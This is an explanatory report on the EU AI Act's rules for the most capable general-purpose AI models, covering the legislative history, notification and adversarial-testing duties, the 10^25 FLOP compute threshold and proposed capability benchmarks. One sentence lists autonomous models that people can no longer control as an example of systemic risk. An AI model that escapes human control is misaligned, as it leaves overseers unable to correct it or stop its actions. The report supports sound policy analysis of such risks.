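# Registration and mandatory security testing of the most capable AI models under EU rules

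## What the rules cover and how they came about

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring exams. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, whatever they are used for. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. They must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test their models for large-scale risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties and to evaluate models itself.

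### Models, products and systemic risk

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Before offering a model to customers, a company usually adds an interface, instructions and filters, and sometimes connects it to a search engine. The Act calls the result an "AI system". GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that has run on it. The same model can be used in one firm's coding assistant and another firm's exam-marking program.

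The rules for AI systems depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as CV-sorting software, to uses that the Act leaves mostly unregulated. The rules for models apply whatever the model's eventual use, according to the Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A firm that builds a product on its own model has to follow both sets of rules.

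The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The Act's recitals (an explanatory preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties) give one marker of generality: a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns from the data without human labels. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the Commission's later guidelines use a different test: a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic).

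Under the Act, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the special abilities of the most advanced models. This differs from banking, where the term refers to the risk that one failure causes others. The harm the Act covers can be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread through the many products that depend on a model. The Commission's examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that people can no longer control.

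The legal test for the class is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the test is relative, a model could in principle enter the class on release and drop out some years later without having changed, because the most advanced models had improved. Kutterer warned in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that if a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, the definition might exclude harms that smaller models also cause, even once those harms reach a systemic scale.

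In practice, much of the classification depends on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models on criteria such as tested capability or number of users.

### Who carries the duties, and who enforces them

The duties fall on the "provider", which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider has its offices and whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that offers Europeans a chatbot built on its model has placed the model on the market, even if it never sells the model separately.

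Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply to both open and closed models.

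The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all of this. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) put the Office's staff at more than 125 in July 2026, against a planned 140 or more, with one unit devoted to the systemic risks of the most capable models. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and helped to shape these provisions, so his favourable view of them calls for some caution, though the staff figure is probably reliable. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, but not the rules for models, which the Office enforces.

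A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office on classifying and evaluating models, and can formally alert it to risky ones. Panel members cannot have ties to AI providers. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement started, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### From a law about uses to a law about models

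None of this was in the original plan. Under the EU's usual procedure, the Commission drafts a law, then the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then negotiate a single text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's compromises.

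The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated only uses of AI. It treated model developers as suppliers. In a passage that Kutterer quotes, it asked third parties, including suppliers of "pre-trained models", to cooperate "as appropriate" with the makers and users of AI systems. The Commission expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers. That was a reasonable assumption for narrow models, each trained for one task, which were the kind the Commission mostly had in mind.

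Uuk recalls that his institute and others pointed out the gap in the public consultation of August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Accounts of the Council's first response differ. Uuk says the Slovenian presidency suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, while Kutterer writes that the same presidency explicitly excluded it. Both can be right, since excluding general-purpose AI from a law is one way of treating it separately, but that clause was not an early version of today's rules.

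The French presidency went further in 2022 and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. The position left the details to a later Commission measure. It still tied the duties to high-risk uses, so, as Kutterer points out, a developer could have avoided them by excluding such uses in its terms.

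Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react. Its lead committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023, Inside Privacy (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) summary. The new Article 28b introduced "foundation models" into the legal text, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted, and gave their developers duties regardless of risk category. A foundation model was one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the term meant much the same as "general-purpose AI model" does now.

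Parliament's text introduced the idea of registration. Under Article 28b, a developer would have had to register its foundation model in the EU database for high-risk AI systems, set up a quality management system and keep technical documentation for ten years (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) lists the same registration duty. It would have applied to foundation models in general, regardless of size or capability. Parliament also wanted independent experts to help find and reduce foreseeable risks.

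However, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from April of that year, already contained a cut-off based on computing resources, like the later one. It defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no figure.

### Autumn 2023: vetted testers, then a revolt

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sent national governments a note on 17 October titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). Later notes in the series have the same title. An annex outlined a tier of "very capable foundation models", whose capabilities go beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood".

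Outside testing was central to the sketch. Before a very capable model went on the market, and again if the developer retrained it, outside specialists would have had to red-team it (attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses). The AI Office would have vetted these specialists and kept a register of them, an arrangement based on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Office would also have received the test results. After release, independent auditors or researchers would have carried out regular checks, but only of the transparency duties. As a last resort, the Office could have suspended a model.

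The sketch also contained most of the current test for deciding which models the rules cover. A model trained with compute above a threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the Office. The provider could contest this presumption, and the Office could in exceptional cases classify a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after scientists had flagged it. A further tier would have covered widely used general-purpose systems, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, and would also have required outside red-teaming.

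The presidency called these ideas "landing zones" and offered them without draft legal text. No government had agreed to them, so outside testing was a suggestion, not a rule that the EU adopted and later repealed.

Industry objected quickly. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 24 October with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, rejected a definition based on compute and complained that the plan for vetted testers was unclear. Its counter-proposal kept red-teaming before release by outside testers whom the AI Office had vetted, but exempted developers that published their model and risk documentation. At least part of the industry could therefore accept compulsory outside testing, provided that it applied to closed competitors.

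Negotiators met on the same day. Taylor Wessing wrote the following month that an agreement on tiers had initially seemed within reach, but according to the Council of the EU's note of 24 November, the two sides discussed tiers without agreeing on anything. A November compromise from the presidency already made some concessions on outside testers. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, by the law firm Akin, says the compromise provided for adversarial evaluation of "high-impact" models by internal or qualified external red teams.

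The talks then nearly collapsed. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a November meeting early after governments backed away from rules for foundation models. France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that the rules would hurt European developers such as the French start-up Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

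Italy joined France and Germany in a joint paper. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) made it public on 19 November. The three governments backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, developers would publish technical data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and companies would get some leeway over sanctions.

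Their stated principle was that the Act regulates applications, not the technology itself. This describes the 2021 proposal accurately, but it does not answer the objection that had reopened the question, which is that some risks of a model that can do thousands of things cannot be traced to any single application. The point about Mistral is a separate argument about who bears the cost, and a high enough threshold would largely address it.

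Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only in addition to binding rules. Agence Europe reported at the end of November that they wanted compulsory evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, the Commission had proposed two tiers by 1 December and the Council remained divided.

### What the December deal kept and what it dropped

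The presidency's draft of 28 November, in another Council of the EU note, looks much more like the final law. It replaced "very capable foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and included the definition of high-impact capabilities. Providers would notify the Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying for this class, and the Commission would publish a list of such models. The draft dropped the vetted testers and kept adversarial testing, inside or outside the company, only as something to describe in the technical documentation "where applicable". Judging only from the dates, this seems to have been a concession to the November revolt.

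Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 that was stricter than the November draft in two ways. It lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, after a debate in which the figures had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer. It also restored mandatory adversarial testing, which providers of models with systemic risk must conduct and document. The legal scholar Hacker (2023), writing the next day, called the list of duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but thought the threshold was still too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it.

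Parliament wanted foundation models in general to be registered in a database. The final rules instead require notification to the Commission, and only for models in the systemic-risk class. Parliament also wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body, but it became part of the Commission.

The rules kept the whole trigger mechanism from the October sketch: the presumption based on compute, the provider's right to contest it, and designation below the threshold. They dropped the separate tier for widely used systems, and the number of business users became one of the factors the Commission weighs when it designates a model. They also dropped the pre-release check by vetted outsiders. Developers are responsible for testing before release, and no provision makes a release wait for an official test.

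France, Germany and Italy got a code, but it serves a different function from the one they wanted. Providers can use the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet duties that bind them whether or not they follow it. The Code is also weaker than the codes in the November draft, which would have given providers that followed them a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission states in its questions and answers that following the present Code gives no such presumption.

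The European Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary of the vote.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, evaluate a model, demand measures to reduce its risks, have it removed from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

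In May 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that GDN Online described as "watered-down" AI rules with delayed implementation. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. MLex's *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* reports that the delay concerns the obligations for high-risk AI systems. Those obligations govern uses of AI, so the delay does not affect the dates above.

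The Omnibus appears to have changed nothing of substance for the most capable models. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists, among other changes, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and a later deadline for national test environments, but no amendment to the duties of model providers. The Commission also began enforcement on the original date. The most closely related change concerns who supervises products built on a model, such as chatbots, and leaves the rules for the model itself as they were. It clarifies when the AI Office supervises a product whose maker also developed the underlying model, and leaves certain areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions, to national authorities.

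| Part of the scheme | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation by the Commission on other criteria | Law in force; the Commission is reviewing the threshold |
| Notification | The provider tells the Commission that a model meets, or will meet, the test | Law in force |
| Developer testing: the duty | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, by the provider | Law in force |
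| Developer testing: the detail | Methods and procedures in the 2025 Code of Practice | Voluntary code |
| Official testing: the power | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Law in force; usable since 2 August 2026 |
| Official testing before every release | A compulsory check by a public body before a model reaches the market | Proposal |

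## Using training compute as the trigger

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Training compute is used as a proxy because capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still has the figure that negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

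The compute threshold creates a presumption, which is weaker than a definition because a provider can contest it and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The threshold still matters a great deal in practice, because a provider above it must produce the evidence to avoid the classification. Training compute is also currently the only thing that can oblige a developer to notify, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

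### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the usual rule of thumb:

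training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Three published models show how it works.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |

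DeepSeek-V3, in the last row, is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The formula should use 37 billion, because the threshold is measured in operations and idle parameters perform none. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, say explicitly that only active parameters count. The guidelines give the rule of thumb only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For other designs, a provider multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the same result as counting active parameters.

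The rule of thumb leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a long text to one another, but this matters little for most models. When Erben and colleagues calculated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in full, they got 4.06 × 10^25, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 under the rule of thumb, a difference of about 6%.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size passes 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI reached in July 2024, would take less than two and a half days.

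Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, which is a fairly demanding standard. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggested requiring both and taking the geometric mean, but the Commission did not adopt this. Because of the 30% margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

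### What goes into the total

The Act's recitals say that the total includes compute used for methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first stage on general text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines give the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used in later training stages.

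The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written for use in training, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples that the developer discards. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if the same model does both, generation accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute in this example.

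Erben and colleagues had recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because nobody can reliably tell which model generated a given dataset, though they conceded that the recital mentions synthetic data by name. The Commission addressed this difficulty by exempting public data. As a side effect, a developer could lower its compute total by publishing a dataset it had generated, although this would also give the data to its competitors.

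If a developer merges several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, it has to include the compute that went into those parameters. On the other hand, the guidelines leave out:

- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- research experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- the training of "auxiliary" models, such as the reward models that grade a model's answers during training
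- the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation

The first exclusion is sensible, since a developer should not come closer to the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly. The last is the most generous. Suppose a company uses a dense parent model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and writing the private data takes 8 × 10^24, so the total of 9.8 × 10^24 is just below the threshold. The parent's own training, which may have taken several times 10^25 FLOP, does not count toward the total.

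The law firm DLA Piper wrongly tells clients in published advice that a distilled model's compute total must include the compute used to create the original model. The guidelines list that compute among their exclusions.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

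The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would have covered small changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model.

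If a company takes Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It must also count the original compute, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold, so the new model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the original model is already in the systemic-risk class, a modification that uses more than a third of its training compute automatically puts the new model in that class too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. For models outside the class, the modifier's duties are lighter and cover only the modification, for example documenting the new training data.

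According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the limit, and the Commission intends this. But a third of the original model's training compute is still a very high limit for the largest models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could modify the model using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold and still stay below the limit.

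DLA Piper reports seeing institutions fine-tune open models with modest amounts of data and quickly change their capabilities materially, using nowhere near a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's R1 is a similar case. Erben and colleagues note that this "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, got about 20% of its training compute after pre-training, or a quarter of what pre-training used. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below the one-third limit. The broader test of "significant change" could still apply, but it has no numerical threshold for the modifier to use.

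### The case for compute

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it early. Companies reserve chips and settle on a model's size before they start a large training run, and Erben and colleagues think a developer can usually be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final run begins. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, so a regulator that relied on them alone would hear about a model only after the developer had spent the money, and perhaps not long before release.

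Compute is also easy to estimate. The European Commission notes that it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, so the law can set one threshold instead of two. Every serious developer already tracks its chip use because of the cost. That cost also helps keep small companies below the threshold. In early 2025, the Commission estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost tens of millions of euros.

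Engineers can disagree at length about whether a model "matches" the most advanced ones, but their estimates of its training compute usually differ by less than a factor of two. That is small compared with proposals to move the threshold, which are typically for a factor of ten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that compute rules of this kind depend on self-reported figures, so using compute to limit disputes assumes that developers report it honestly.

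Training compute is a useful trigger only if it is related to capability, and it clearly is. In data on 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more compute tended to predict the next token better. Compute is less closely linked to the abilities people worry about. It predicts average scores over many tasks reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and a dangerous ability may well be a single task.

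Researchers were already debating compute thresholds in detail in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) supported them but wanted regulators to update them and complement them with other measures. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, so the two works are not independent. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued the same year as Heim and Koessler that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, for rules to rely so heavily on compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) repeats the related criticism that 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary figures without scientific grounding. That criticism is fair but not very serious, since any legal limit on a continuous quantity is somewhat arbitrary. Hooker's objection is more serious, and the developments since 2024 mostly bear on it.

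### Where compute and capability come apart

Developers keep finding better algorithms that achieve the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that pace has continued since December 2023, about 4 × 10^23 FLOP would now achieve the performance that required 10^25 when negotiators agreed the threshold. A fourteen-month halving time would put the figure at 1.7 × 10^24, and a five-month halving time would put it at 7 × 10^22. Erben and colleagues add that measuring these gains at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so eight months can't be assumed to be a constant.

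Individual models show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI tested its method for estimating a model's training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Some of this gap is estimation error, because the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Still, Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model above the legal threshold even though its training compute was below it.

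Through distillation, a small model can gain much of a large model's ability, but the guidelines don't count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. The Commission had no obvious alternative. A developer that distills another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it, and Erben and colleagues found no workable way to translate a parent model's compute into its contribution to the student. As a result, the compute total is the poorest guide to capability for models that gained theirs from other models.

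In reinforcement learning, a later training stage, a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. The compute for those attempts seems to count as training compute under the guidelines' reasoning on synthetic data. This matters because the attempts can use most of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the older example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

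The counting is sound here, but a little compute can improve a model a lot at this stage. The Allen Institute for AI trained its model Tülu 405B on human-style preferences using roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but it took very little compute, and such methods can improve particular skills far more than the average.

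Reasoning models do better when they spend longer on a question, but the compute this takes is not training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU Act nor the American reporting rule, since revoked, attaches duties to compute used when a model runs. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: using heavy run-time compute, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after its first training.

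There is indirect evidence that run-time compute has already weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI declined to apply its benchmark method to OpenAI's o1 and o3 because their extra run-time compute would have distorted the estimates. However, a legal threshold for run-time compute would be awkward because the amount varies between users and questions, and the developer cannot know it before release.

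**Specialised models.** A model may be dangerous in one field without being large. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues this about ESM3, a biological model that works with proteins, and proposes that the Commission designate it. Its developer trained it on about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Compute may be a smaller obstacle to designation than the requirement that a systemic-risk model also be a general-purpose one. The guidelines' indicator for general-purpose models includes the ability to generate language, images or video, and the guidelines treat models built only for weather or physical systems as outside the rules.

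The formula counts training tokens regardless of their content. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing a small part of the data barely changes the compute, and replacing it with the same amount of other text doesn't change the compute. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore carry different risks.

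The case also shows the limits of filtering. Kimi's predecessor scored 33% on the same test, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot has since published the model's weights (its parameters), and anyone can try to train the missing knowledge back in with a tiny fraction of the original compute, too little to meet the one-third indicator.

### How many models are above the line

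In December 2023, Hacker counted a handful of models above the compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33, and found another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Its list includes models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral, Huawei, ByteDance and the oil company Saudi Aramco.

The count is uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish the details needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. The count also differs from the number of regulated models, because it leaves out variants built on the same base and includes models whether or not their developers offer them in the EU.

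Forecasts agree that the number of models above the compute thresholds will grow, but disagree on how fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and a median of 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 models to about 2,000, which is too wide to use in planning an office. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

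### Whether to raise, lower or keep the figure

France and Germany want a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported their campaign in July 2025 in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and wrote that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would free two models made by the French company Mistral from the presumption. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25.

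A better argument for raising the threshold is that the regulator's time is limited. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because the present figure catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine properly. This fits the Act's relative test. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing four- to five-fold a year, so a fixed threshold will fall further below the models it is meant to identify.

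The argument for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve is that dangerous capabilities will take less compute to reach. If a model trained on 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon in 2023, a model with the same ability today is no safer because it took less compute to train or because better models exist. The practical objection is that a threshold low enough to keep up would also cover a great many harmless models. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, partly because society may adapt to a given capability and learn to defend against it.

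The disagreement is largely about the purpose of the threshold. A regulator should raise it to get early warning of new capabilities, or lower it to cover every model with a given dangerous capability. The Act's definition favours early warning.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would have removed the presumption from several of the best models then available. On Epoch AI's list from that time, only Grok-3 and (speculatively) Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Another 23 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had estimates between the two thresholds, and eight had no estimate. This objection to 10^26 has weakened since, because training runs have grown.

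Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the estimate for Grok-3. This threshold would have covered Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it separates old models from new ones no better than a fixed threshold does. It would also make planning harder, since a competitor's training run could change a developer's legal position.

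Keeping the figure makes the rule predictable, which helps developers because they plan training runs months ahead. Setting the threshold too low also does limited harm, because a provider can contest the presumption. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects to the whole approach, arguing that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the technological neutrality of the original Act. The objection has some merit, but it could apply to almost any test simple enough to use before a model exists.

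The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, but has been slow to decide. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, and criteria for systemic risk among the postponed items. Erben and colleagues recommended a higher threshold partly because the Commission can still designate models that fall below it. Reviewing the threshold first is therefore awkward, because a higher one would make designation more important, and the Commission needs the criteria to designate models.

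## Using capability tests as the trigger

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so an obvious alternative is to test the model and regulate it based on the results. The Act already defines high-impact capabilities in terms of ability, but the Commission has not set a test score that puts a model in the class. The most detailed proposals come from six studies by outside experts, which the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published in October 2025. The six studies, which include the compute study by Erben and colleagues, represent their authors' opinions and have no legal force.

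Two of the studies address related questions. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* examines when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. A regulator could compare the two models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions, or use a proxy such as the compute spent on the modification, as the Commission's one-third indicator does. According to the CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the other study proposes counting a model's users. A widely used model can do large-scale harm without being especially capable, so user numbers could supplement a capability test but not replace it.

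### From an ability to a cut-off

Anyone writing a capability rule has to decide which abilities count, which tests measure them, the test conditions, the cut-off score, and who does the testing. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) works through all of these decisions for an index of general ability.

They build the index from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark qualifies if researchers widely accept it, if it adds an ability that the others miss, and if the best models have not already reached its ceiling. It should also be cheap. As a rule of thumb, running it should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. Their suggested basket has six benchmarks:

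- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which the model repairs real software
- a subset of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering

In the question-and-answer tests, the model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples. It takes most of the tests three times, and the tester averages the scores. In the last two benchmarks, the model acts as an agent, which means it uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model at least a command line, Python and a file editor.

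To show how the scores combine, they ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. That single sum accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores. To calculate it, a tester writes each score as a fraction, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds up the results and subtracts 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculation looks like this:

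| Benchmark | GPT-4o's score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 1.98 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's index score is 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. After adjusting for how widely the scores vary, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the weight, so a plain average would give much the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer that average as a simpler alternative.

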